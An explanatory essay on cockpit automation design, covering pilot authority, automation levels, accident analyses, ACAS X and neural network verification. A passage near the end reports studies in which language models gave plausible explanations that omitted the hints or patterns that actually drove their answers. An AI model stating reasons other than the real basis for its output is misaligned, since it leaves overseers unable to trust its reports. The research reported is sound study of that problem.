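Meeting a principle does not guarantee safety. In 1987, a Northwest DC-9-82 crashed in Detroit, killing 154 people on board, after the crew did not extend the flaps and the take-off warning failed. Asiana 214, a 777, crashed even though that aircraft's thrust levers move with the automation.

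The principles can conflict. HOLD puts pilots in command of the thrust levers, but it makes the 777's autothrottle less predictable. Billings recognised this kind of trade-off and wrote that highly adaptable automation may be hard to predict. He also suggested that automation ask for consent more often instead of carrying on unless the pilot objects, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep pilots from consenting without thinking.

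His later book, *Aviation Automation*, identifies the main problems as complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. The 777's autothrottle had all four.

### Who has the last word

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether the pilot or the automation should have final authority. An A320 has hard limits, which pilots can exceed only by switching off some of the flight control computers. On the 777, pilots can exceed the limits by using more force. Billings compared the A320 with the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, which also had limits that pilots could override. He preferred these soft limits and argued that hard ones put the designer in command instead of the pilot.

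One of his examples was a wide-body airliner whose crew banked 50 degrees to avoid a collision. In a level turn, the load on the aircraft, as a multiple of its weight, is:

load = 1 ÷ cos(bank angle)

At a bank of 50 degrees, the load factor is about 1.6. The A320 allows a bank of 67 degrees, where the load factor is about 2.6, so its protection would not have prevented that turn. Billings had a stronger argument in several cases where pilots pulled harder than the legal limit and saved the aircraft, though with damage. Hard limits would have prevented those manoeuvres, but they might also have prevented some of the dives that made the manoeuvres necessary.

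An advantage of hard limits is that a frightened pilot does not have to judge how far to pull. A pilot about to hit a hill can pull the stick fully back and let the computers hold a safe angle of attack. Soft limits do not stop a pilot who is determined to do the wrong thing. The captain of Colgan 3407, for example, overrode a stick pusher that was correctly lowering the nose. But hard limits can cause harm when the sensors are wrong. On the Lufthansa A321 in 2014, bad sensor data led the protection to lower the nose when it should not have.

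The better choice therefore depends on whether false measurements or mistaken pilots cause more harm, which varies by function. Billings thought such emergencies were too rare for data to settle the question. A company's general philosophy is also a poor guide to a particular function. Boeing's philosophy favours the pilot, yet on the MAX Boeing disabled the cutoff that let pilots stop nose-down trim by pulling on the column.

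Hard limits on the pilot are harder to justify when a learned function estimates the quantity that triggers them, because the estimate may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Hard limits on the learned function itself are much easier to justify, because they take no authority from the pilot.

### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. At level 7, it acts and then tells the person. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

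Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this in 2000 by rating automation separately for four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An airliner's collision alert is highly automated in the first three stages, because it detects the other aircraft, predicts its path and chooses a climb or descent. The pilot usually carries out the manoeuvre, but on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can do it, which raises only the fourth rating.

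In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. This harm was greatest when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. Designers therefore have a reason to be wary of extending a camera system that marks other aircraft so that it also steers around them.

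Critics object that a level describes what the machine does but not how people work with it. Two autopilots could both be at level 7, meaning they act first and inform the pilot afterwards. One might show a single word for ten seconds, while the other showed what it would do next and let the pilot change it. The second would be much easier to work with. In 2012, a task force of the US Defense Science Board recommended that the Defense Department stop using levels of autonomy, partly because they focused too much on the computer.

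A single scale also implies that more automation means less human control. Some researchers now rate the two separately, because a design can have high levels of both. For example, an autopilot can fly precisely and still disconnect when the pilot moves the stick.

### People and machines as one system

Erik Hollnagel and Woods proposed in the 1980s that engineers should design and judge people and machines together as a joint cognitive system. Edwin Hutchins gave an example in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). Before landing, a crew used a card to look up the right speeds for the aircraft's weight, then set small markers at those speeds around the airspeed dial. Neither pilot then had to remember the numbers, because a glance showed whether the needle was in the right place. Replacing the dial with a plain number would have removed part of the crew's memory, even if the number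 was more accurate.

This approach changes what counts as a failure. Woods and Sarter found that designers often defended automation after an accident by saying it had "performed as designed". If the crew and the automation are one system, this defence fails, because the design includes how the two work together. They also found that pilots' workarounds kept many poor features from causing harm, so a badly designed system can still have a good safety record. Clumsy automation needs the most attention when something has gone wrong, which is when pilots have the least to spare.

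Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues set out in 2004 what a machine would need to be a good team member. Three of their requirements are especially useful for judging a cockpit:

- **Observable.** Pilots can see what the automation is doing and what it is about to do. Showing only the current mode is not enough.
- **Directable.** Pilots can change what it does without losing its help altogether. On Ethiopian 302, the crew could stop MCAS with the cutout switches only by giving up their own electric trim.
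- **Mutually predictable.** Pilots can anticipate the automation, and it can anticipate them. MCAS was designed around pilots who would trim all the way back to neutral each time, and the first officer of Lion Air 610 trimmed in short bursts.

De Winter and Dodou accept that such theories help designers think about what matters, but object that they offer no way to decide whether to automate a particular task and are hard to prove wrong. This criticism is fair when applied to "team player" as a slogan, but less fair for directability, since an engineer reviewing MCAS could have asked which switch stopped it and what else that switch disconnected.

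### What carries over to learned automation

In 1991, Billings expected artificial intelligence to enter the cockpit slowly, perhaps starting with electronic libraries. That was a good forecast, as Airbus and Mistral are starting with documentation. He also thought decision-making systems should probably not adapt, because pilots would find them less predictable. He wrote that pilots work with copilots who learn on the job, but would trust a machine less if they could not see how it worked. Fixing a network's weights before it enters service removes part of this problem, but each retrained version may still behave differently from the last.

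The principles about authority carry over best to machine learning because applying them doesn't depend on understanding how a network makes decisions. Pilots can disconnect a network as easily as any other controller, and engineers can limit its commands from outside. A network can also wait for consent before it acts.

Predictability and shared intent are harder to achieve. A conventional autopilot climbing to 3,000 feet stores that altitude as its target, so the display can show it. A network trained to fly an approach may not store any value that corresponds to what it will do next. Designers could add a display that forecasts the network's actions, but they would have to check the forecasts as carefully as they check the network.

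Machine learning makes the monitoring task that Bainbridge called impossible even harder. If a neural network marks an aircraft two miles away in a camera image and the pilot looks but sees nothing, the pilot cannot tell whether the network made a mistake or detected something the pilot missed, which is the reason for having it. The override that EASA requires at Level 2 is of limited use if the pilot cannot tell when to use it. Radar, or a position signal from the other aircraft, would be a better check on the network than the pilot's eyes.

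### Whether a human-centred design can fail

The label "human-centred" rules out very little. Boeing could have called HOLD human-centred because it did not override the pilot's hand on the levers, and its critics could have said the opposite because it confused pilots. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a human factors design standard, rewrites many of Billings's ideas as rules, some of them as loose as the originals. One rule is to automate "with good reason" and to support users "where appropriate", and almost any designer could claim to have done both.

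Gawron describes how Vakil and Hansman measured the automation of four Boeing models by its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. A simple program with three yes-or-no decisions, for example, has a complexity of 4. Changes between modes scored extremely high, and the 93 pilots who answered a survey identified the same changes as troublesome. A manufacturer could set a maximum score and simplify any design that exceeded it, but this would not work for a neural network. The program that runs one mostly multiplies and adds, with few yes-or-no decisions, so it would score low however complicated its behaviour was.

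Tests with pilots work for both kinds of automation. The thresholds below are only examples, and a manufacturer would have to choose its own before seeing the results.

| Requirement | Test | The design fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Pause a simulated flight without warning and ask what is controlling the airspeed | More than 5 percent of pilots are wrong |
| Predictable | Describe a situation and ask what the automation will do next | More than 5 percent are wrong |
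| Directable | Ask busy pilots to correct one wrong target | They have to switch off a function they still need |
| In command | Make the automation send the worst command it is allowed to send | Any crew loses control |

The 777's autothrottle would probably have failed the second test, since even some of Asiana's training captains predicted its behaviour wrongly.

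## What the accidents share and how far their lessons reach

Most advice on designing cockpit automation came from studying failures. Engineers who apply it to learned automation need to know what those failures have in common and whether a collection of crashes can support general conclusions. The table compares eight accidents, with the two 737 MAX crashes in one row.

| Flight | Trigger | What the automation did | What the crew could see or hear | Time available | What changed afterwards |
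|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios 522 (2005) | Pressurisation switch left on manual | Sounded a horn and flew on | A horn with two meanings | Under 8 minutes from the horn to the last radio call | Better procedures for interpreting the horn |
| Qantas 72 (2008) | False data spikes from one unit | Pitched the nose down twice | Fluctuating readings and false warnings | None before the first dive | Airbus redesigned the calculation |
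| Colgan 3407 (2009) | Crew let the speed fall | Held altitude, then disconnected | Low-speed cues | 27 seconds from the stall warning | Compulsory stall and upset training |
| Air France 447 (2009) | Ice in three airspeed probes | Disconnected and removed stall protection | The functions lost, but not the cause | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning | New probes, upset training |
| Qantas 32 (2010) | Engine burst | Listed faults and kept the autopilot working | More than 50 messages | An hour and three-quarters | Clearer fuel tank status |
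| Asiana 214 (2013) | Pilot overrode the thrust levers | Left the engines at idle | The word HOLD and a falling airspeed | 77 seconds from HOLD to impact | New autothrottle logic on later 777s, apparently |
| Lion Air 610 (2018), Ethiopian 302 (2019) | One false angle-of-attack reading | Trimmed nose-down repeatedly | Shaking column, disagreeing speeds and altitudes | Flights of about 11 and 5 minutes | MCAS compares two sensors and acts once |

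Asiana's autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it to. Air France's automation disconnected when its data became unreliable, while MCAS kept acting on false data. A remedy for one of these problems can cause another. After Air France 447, a designer might want automation to stay engaged when sensors disagree, but the redesigned MCAS is safer because it switches off when they do. After Asiana 214, a designer might want automation to act without a pilot's command, as MCAS did.

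In most of these cases, the crew lacked a fact that the aircraft's computers had or could have worked out. Air France 447's computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, and each MAX had a second sensor that would have shown the first was wrong. But a clearer message would not have helped every crew. Colgan 3407's displays showed the falling speed, and the crew of Qantas 32 already had too many messages.

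More time helps, but it explains less than it appears to in the table. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) compares five accidents that the FAA chose. Four are in the table, and the fifth is US Airways 1549, an Airbus A320 that hit birds about 2,800 feet above New York in January 2009 and lost thrust in both engines. Its crew had just under four minutes, less than either MAX crew, and could not finish a checklist written for higher altitudes. They ditched in the Hudson River and everyone survived. One difference is that the Airbus crew knew at once what had failed, whereas the MAX crews never identified the faulty sensor.

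Chandra and colleagues put more weight on the crews' experience, but call their inferences "somewhat speculative". Five accidents are too few to separate the effect of experience from the effect of the fault, especially since the two less successful crews had the same fault.

### Accident rates by generation

Automation would not be worth the risk if these accidents were typical of it. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations and gives each generation's ten-year average fatal accident rate.

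| Generation | Examples | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Boeing 707, DC-8 | Dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2, from 1964 | Boeing 727, DC-10 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3, from 1980 | Boeing 757, most 737s including the MAX | Electronic displays, flight computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
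| 4, from 1988 | Airbus A320 and A330, Boeing 777 | Computers between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

Fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025. They would have had about 23 fatal accidents that year at the second generation's rate, compared with about one at their own average rate.

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth generations, because their figures cover the same decade. The two MAX crashes account for little of the gap in fatal accident rates. If the third generation averaged 14 million flights a year, roughly its 2025 total, it had about 20 fatal accidents in the decade. Without the MAX crashes, its rate would fall only from 0.14 to about 0.13 per million flights.

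The rates also depend on which accidents Airbus counts. It includes accidents that caused only serious injuries, but leaves out turboprop accidents such as Colgan 3407 and accidents on flights without paying passengers or cargo, such as XL Airways 888T. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not established the cause. Including it would raise the overall rate for 2025 from 0.09 to 0.11. Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights that year.

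Envelope protection should prevent loss of control in flight. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that fourth-generation airliners have a 91 percent lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than third-generation ones, and had none in the decade to 2025. The Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 accidents happened before that decade. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recorded no loss-of-control accidents for any type of airliner in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

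Much else improved over the same years. A joint FAA and industry working group on how crews manage an aircraft's flight path lists more reliable engines, better procedures, teamwork training, better simulators and the sharing of safety data (PARC/CAST, 2013). The group also reports that a programme of safety measures cut the fatality rate of American commercial aviation by 83 percent between 1998 and 2007. Airlines keep their aircraft for decades, so new designs alone could hardly have produced such a fast drop.

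Some of the gains came from automation that leaves the flying to pilots. Fatal accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground were 87 percent rarer in third-generation aircraft than in second-generation ones. Airbus attributes the drop to navigation displays and terrain warnings, which show pilots where the ground is but do not steer the aircraft.

Nobody can say precisely how much automation has contributed to aviation's safety record. Accidents are now so rare that the effect of a single change can take up to six years to appear in the statistics, according to the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019). The industry makes thousands of other changes in that time. Accident rates are good evidence that automation has not made flying more dangerous overall, but they cannot show that any particular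 automated function is safe.

The accidents also show that a problem can persist while the overall risk falls. Gawron's list of automation-related accidents goes back to 1972, when an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 crashed near Miami. Its crew was absorbed in a landing gear fault and did not notice before the crash that a light push on the control wheel had disengaged the altitude-hold mode. Asiana's crew also missed a mode change four decades later, when flying was far safer.

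### Flights that did not crash

Aviation safety investigators study the few flights that fail and hardly examine the millions that succeed, a bias that Holbrook and colleagues see as the reverse of one from the Second World War. Analysts then plotted the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour, and the statistician Abraham Wald argued that it should go where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. Accident investigations instead select the flights that failed. If a crew misreads a mode and crashes, the crash alone cannot show how dangerous misreading is, because many other crews may have done the same and landed safely.

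The 2013 working group could make some of the missing comparisons. It reviewed investigations of 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, along with 734 reports that pilots and controllers had submitted to an American database. It also had data that trained observers had collected on 9,155 ordinary flights around the world.

| Type of flight | Share with an aircraft malfunction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flights | 20 percent |
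| Major incidents | More than 50 percent |
| Accidents | 15 percent |

Malfunctions were slightly less common among the accidents than among ordinary flights, though they should be much more common if they greatly increased the risk of an accident. This is weak evidence that malfunctions are harmless, because the 15 percent is only four of 26 accidents and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 35 percent. Also, observers on ordinary flights noted malfunctions as possible threats, while accident investigators named only those they considered a factor. The figures do show that crews routinely deal with malfunctions without having an accident. PARC/CAST concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks in this way and that the aviation system "is designed to rely on that mitigation".

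The group also found mode selection errors in 27 percent of the accidents and hand-flying errors in more than 60 percent. Those figures are not measures of danger without the same comparison with ordinary flights.

The group's work offers a partial check on the findings from the later accidents. The group used only investigations completed by July 2009, before the final reports on Air France 447, Asiana 214 and the MAX, and still found mode confusion, weak hand-flying and false sensor data that could set off a cascade of alerts. The check is not fully independent, because the group's members knew about some later accidents when they published.

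Hindsight distorts how investigators see the accidents they study. Once they know that a flight ended in a stall, one word on a display looks like an obvious clue, and Asiana's unstable approach looks like one that any sensible crew would have abandoned. But on the observed flights, 87 percent of unstable approaches ended in a landing within all limits, and another 10 percent ended in a safe landing that exceeded one, for instance by touching down slightly long. Crews abandoned the other 3 percent, and 98 percent of those go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. A pilot with that experience could see continuing as normal and going around as the harder choice. Going around may still be the right rule, because one crash does more harm than many minor deviations.

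Studying near misses does not remove the bias. The working group found no simple relationship between how often an error appeared in incidents and how often it appeared in accidents. For example, air traffic controllers may catch an aircraft that strays sideways before it is harmed, while there are fewer safeguards against other errors.

### Keeping pilots or removing them

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same accidents. The case for removing pilots starts from the share of accidents that involve human error, which Holbrook and colleagues put at up to 80 percent. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) cites crews as a cause in more than 60 percent of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. Uber reasoned this way in its air taxi plans and concluded that operators would want full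 autonomy as quickly as possible.

These percentages leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. Suppose there is roughly one fatal accident per 10 million flights, and removing pilots would prevent 80 percent of them. That would avoid 0.8 accidents per 10 million flights. Crews would have dealt with about 2 million malfunctions on those flights. If the automation turned just one in 2.5 million malfunctions into a fatal accident that a crew would have prevented, the benefit would disappear. Many malfunctions are trivial, but the automation would have to handle almost all of the serious ones correctly.

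The case for keeping pilots is also incomplete. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published by the American pilots' union ALPA, points to the hazards that crews manage without anyone noticing. The union has an interest in keeping pilots, and one of its members co-chaired the 2013 working group. More importantly, a pilot's successful response does not prove that the flight would have crashed without it. To make the case, researchers would have to estimate how many malfunctions would have ended badly if the automation had handled them alone.

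Developers would also need to know what pilots actually do. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at American airports in which only 12.4 percent of flights fully followed the published path. Some of the deviations may have been useful responses to weather or traffic. If developers built automation to follow the published procedures, they would leave out any such adjustments and might not realise they had removed something useful.

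The European regulator EASA has studied a smaller change, proposed by manufacturers, in which one pilot would fly alone for parts of the cruise while the other slept. It asked whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Researchers compared workload, awareness and decisions in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024, in both normal flight and failures, according to EASA. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the agency's conclusion that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. Before it reconsiders, EASA wants aircraft to have systems for managing workload and monitoring the pilot's health, among others, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Those who want only one pilot at the controls still have to show that this is as safe, though the research did not prove it less safe.

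US Airways 1549 partly supports both sides. The captain chose to land on the river, which the NTSB judged the best chance of a survivable landing. PARC/CAST also quote the NTSB's finding that the A320's protection against an excessive angle of attack "played a positive role".

### Where the analogy holds

Learned controllers have no record of airline service, so nobody can yet compare their accidents with these cockpit automation accidents. The old problems could be worse in learned controllers because their workings are opaque. Airbus could correct a written rule after Qantas 72, but engineers may find no such rule in a neural network.

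A neural network can also behave in ways that nobody has listed. Boeing's manual described the HOLD exception, but a pilot may be the first person to discover an exception in a network's behaviour.

Retraining makes the analogy weaker. A manufacturer can train a network on a newly discovered failure and install the new version across a fleet, while airlines have to teach pilots individually. But each version starts without a service record. If a system completes n flights without a fatal accident, the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. Matching the fourth generation's rate of 0.04 per million would therefore take:

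3 ÷ 0.04 = 75 million flights without a fatal accident

All fourth-generation aircraft together would need more than three and a half years to make that many flights at their 2025 pace. A manufacturer that retrained the network every year would never reach that number, unless it could show that flights made before each retraining still counted.

Large-scale simulation can fill part of the gap. Computers can run millions of approaches with combinations of settings and faults that no test pilot would try, and such a search might have found the 777's trap. However, a simulation includes only the effects its programmers modelled, and for years airline simulators did not represent stalls correctly. The simulation would also need simulated pilots who become confused in the ways real ones do.

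The analogy also depends on who uses the automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare airliners with Tesla's driver assistance, whose users need no special training. American safety investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. If trained pilots rely too much on automation, untrained users may well do so more often, so the cockpit record probably understates the problem elsewhere.

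Automation that is better at diagnosing faults could change the kind of accident that occurs. If airspeed data failed as on Air France 447, a learned system might estimate the speed from thrust, attitude and satellite position, and keep flying while alerting the crew to the failure. That would prevent some abrupt handbacks. But if the estimate were wrong, the system would continue to act on false information, as MCAS did. Limits on its authority would matter more in that case than a well-designed handback.

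## Predictable behaviour versus explanations in learned flight automation

Predictability is the degree to which a trained user can say in advance what the automation will do. Explainability is the degree to which users can get understandable and correct reasons for the automation's output. Automation can have one without the other, although people often group both under "transparency".

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry Auto GCAS, a system that prevents crashes into the ground without using machine learning. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It provides no explanations, but pilots can do without them because the manoeuvre is always the same. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots since 2014.

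ACAS X, a newer system that warns airline pilots of other aircraft, may delay its alert when another aircraft approaches at nearly the same altitude. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that this surprised many people who had worked on the system's predecessor for years. The behaviour was hard to predict, but the reason for it is simple once someone points it out. An early alert could send the pilot the wrong way, because it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up above the other.

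### Who needs which

Large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the predecessor of ACAS X. TCAS issues spoken instructions, called resolution advisories, such as "Climb, climb". Its calculations assume that the pilot begins to respond after five seconds. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word explanation would take six seconds, so the pilot would still be listening when the climb should have started.

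A pilot with five seconds to act needs predictability, including a rule for what to do when instructions conflict. In July 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while the other crew descended as TCAS advised. Pilots' procedures now give a TCAS resolution advisory priority over a controller's instructions, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). A crew that has learned this rule does not have to compare two sets of reasons in an emergency.

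Explanations are more useful when pilots have time to disagree with the system. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, who described monitoring as checking instruments against what they expected. One only checked that the hydraulic pressure was in the green range, without interpreting the exact value. The pilots wanted reasons especially when a system's suggestion differed from their own view.

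An accident investigator has months to produce a correct account of one flight. With the recorded inputs and the same software version, the investigator can reproduce a network's output, then change one input at a time to see which ones affected it. A certifier has to judge future flights, so an explanation of a single output is of little use. The certifier needs evidence of how the system behaves across its whole operating range, and must understand how it works well enough to notice what the tests have missed.

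### Advice computed from costs

Engineers wrote TCAS as a large collection of rules. The software projects both aircraft's paths in straight lines to estimate how soon and how closely they will pass. If an advisory is necessary, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and chooses the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the gentlest instruction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

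Engineers can lose track of the reasons behind written rules too. By 2010, developers no longer knew the justification for some of the many other rules that handle poor sensor data and unusual encounters. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one revision with only a few changes took nearly six years.

ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. For climb and descent advisories, the table describes an encounter by five quantities: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Engineers supply a model of what could happen next, in which the other aircraft may accelerate at random and pilots' response times vary. They also assign a very high penalty to a near mid-air collision, in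 which the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and lower penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer then looks for the advice with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that a near collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 20. If the risk is 0.5 percent without an alert and 0.1 percent with a climb advisory, the expected costs are:

No alert: 0.005 × 10,000 = 50

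Climb: 20 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 30

The table would recommend a climb. If the risks were 0.2 and 0.05 percent, the costs would be 20 and 25, and the system would stay silent.

The computer finds the risks by working backwards, one time step at a time, from the moment of possible collision, when the outcome is known. This method, called dynamic programming, accounts for every path in the model without listing each one. Kochenderfer and colleagues' version took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300-megabyte table. In flight, the system estimates every second where the aircraft might be, averages the table's penalties over those positions, and selects the option with the lowest average.

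This puts ACAS X between written rules and a neural network. Engineers choose the model and the costs, and a computer works out the advice from them. An investigator can look up the cost assigned to each option at a given moment, although each number summarises a vast range of possible futures. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible advisories, which the system issues only when it identifies a potential collision. Pilots cannot predict every choice, but the list is short enough that they can learn in advance how to respond to each advisory.

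### Tuning for pilots

The first optimised version that Holland and colleagues evaluated was substantially safer than TCAS in simulation, but pilots would probably not have accepted it. In one simulated encounter, it switched between climbing and descending ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. Over fifteen months, the team produced nine versions and compared each with TCAS on millions of modelled encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones.

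| Measure | First version compared with TCAS | Ninth version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of direction | Nearly five times more | About two-thirds fewer |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54 percent more | 53 percent fewer |
| Disruptive climb and descend advisories | More | 28 percent fewer |
| Risk of a near collision | Substantially lower | 59 percent lower |

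The team reduced the reversals by raising the penalty for them and making the penalty for a second reversal infinite. They also examined hundreds of encounters by hand and considered a reversal acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred into danger after the first advisory. This gave the pilot a reason for the change that came from the traffic rather than from a recalculation in the software.

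The system also had to avoid unnecessary alerts. A developer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said it had to be "operationally suitable" as well as safe, because engineers could make a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots constantly. The system starts with the least disruptive advisory that should work and strengthens it if the aircraft keep converging. The tuning had a drawback, as the ninth version strengthened its advisories 6 percent more often than TCAS.

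RTCA, an American standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). Developers needed more than simulation to finish the design. They also flew 279 scripted encounters, and a nine-month evaluation with airline pilots led to further changes in the alerts and the tracking of other aircraft.

### What formal verification found

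ACAS Xu, a version for drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. To save memory and look-up time, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate a large table of turn advice. As *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes, each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

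Formal verification covers every input within a stated range, not just the ones testers try. In a network of 300 neurons, each one either outputs zero or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. For any fixed pattern of neurons that output zero, the network is a linear formula, which a program can check exactly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the program has to rule out most of them without examining each one. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

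Researchers wrote ten properties for the networks. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* reports networks that violate this property and two others. A violation gives engineers a specific case to investigate, but it does not always mean that the network is dangerous, because "clear of conflict" may be right if the aircraft will not reach the same height for a long time.

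These checks have become much faster. The original ones took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 checks. However, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that exact verification is impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons, which would exclude most networks that interpret camera images.

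Even a network that passes all ten checks could lead to a collision, because each check covers one piece of advice and an encounter involves a sequence of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses whole encounters and finds some that end in collision, even though it assumes perfect sensors, instant compliance and another aircraft that flies straight. This result applies to prototype networks, not to the table that ACAS X uses on airliners.

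Formal verification can make a network more predictable by proving, for example, that it never advises a left turn in a certain range of encounters, but the proof doesn't explain why. A developer who has enough computer memory to store the original table could use it instead of the networks and avoid the errors they add.

### Recommendations and continuous support

Pilots usually have minutes to choose an airport for a diversion, which leaves time to consider reasons. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared ways of helping 32 professional pilots make this choice in a simulated Airbus A320. The pilots were in four groups of eight:

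- The recommendation group saw up to three suggested airports during an emergency, with coloured highlights on any criteria an airport barely met or failed.
- The continuous-support group saw highlights throughout the flight but no recommendations.
- The combined group had continuous support and received recommendations in an emergency.
- The comparison group had only a table of airport information.

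The "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula, but it used so many criteria that pilots could not easily tell why it favoured an airport.

In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the system recommended Hanover. Hanover looked suitable, but many other flights were diverting there, and the system did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table.

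| Help | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic (of 8) | Average time saved in a different scenario, an engine failure (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 | 85 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 99 |
| Both | 3 | 119 |

Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant, so the experiment cannot establish which form of AI help was safest. The 85-second reduction could also be due to chance. In a medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was also only borderline significant. Many of them had already planned for an urgent landing and used the recommendation to confirm the plan.

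The highlights caused problems even without recommendations. They marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, the main alternative to Hanover. The information was correct, but the colour exaggerated its importance. Pilots considered the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore.

In interviews afterwards, three pilots wondered why the system had made a particular recommendation, while seventeen wanted to know exactly what it took into account, such as whether the flight time to an airport included the approach. Designers can answer that second question in pilot training. The answer also helps pilots predict when the advice will be wrong, as it was when the system ignored the traffic at Hanover.

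### Convincing reasons that may be wrong

Zhang and colleagues review earlier experiments in which explanations led people, including experts, to trust AI advice too much. This seems to happen partly because people do not think the explanations through. Explanations can reduce this overreliance in some conditions, such as when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task. Showing the system's confidence has worked better, but only if the stated confidence is accurate, and models can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Making people decide before they see the advice also helps, though they dislike having to do so.

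Language models add another difficulty because they can give a plausible reason for an answer that is not what produced it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

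Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The hints were also artificial, and the models could often answer without writing out their reasoning. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind researchers found that models had more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to do without written steps. A stated reason can therefore be useful evidence, but developers of a cockpit assistant would have to test it.

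Testers could check an assistant's stated reason by changing it. If the assistant rejects Berlin because of a wet runway, they can run the same case with a dry one. If it still rejects Berlin, the wet runway was not the deciding factor. They should also change facts the assistant did not mention, since one of those may have determined the answer. With ACAS X, the costs in the table directly determine the advice, so a record of them shows the actual basis for the choice.

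### What EASA and the FAA require

EASA's 2024 concept paper divides explainability by audience. Engineers, certifiers and investigators need enough information to understand how a system produced its results, including recorded data from its operation. Pilots and other users need explanations that are clear, relevant and suitably detailed, and they should be able to ask for more. Developers must identify which outputs need an explanation, then decide when to show it, considering how urgent the situation is. Under this approach, a system could wait until after the manoeuvre to explain a collision alert.

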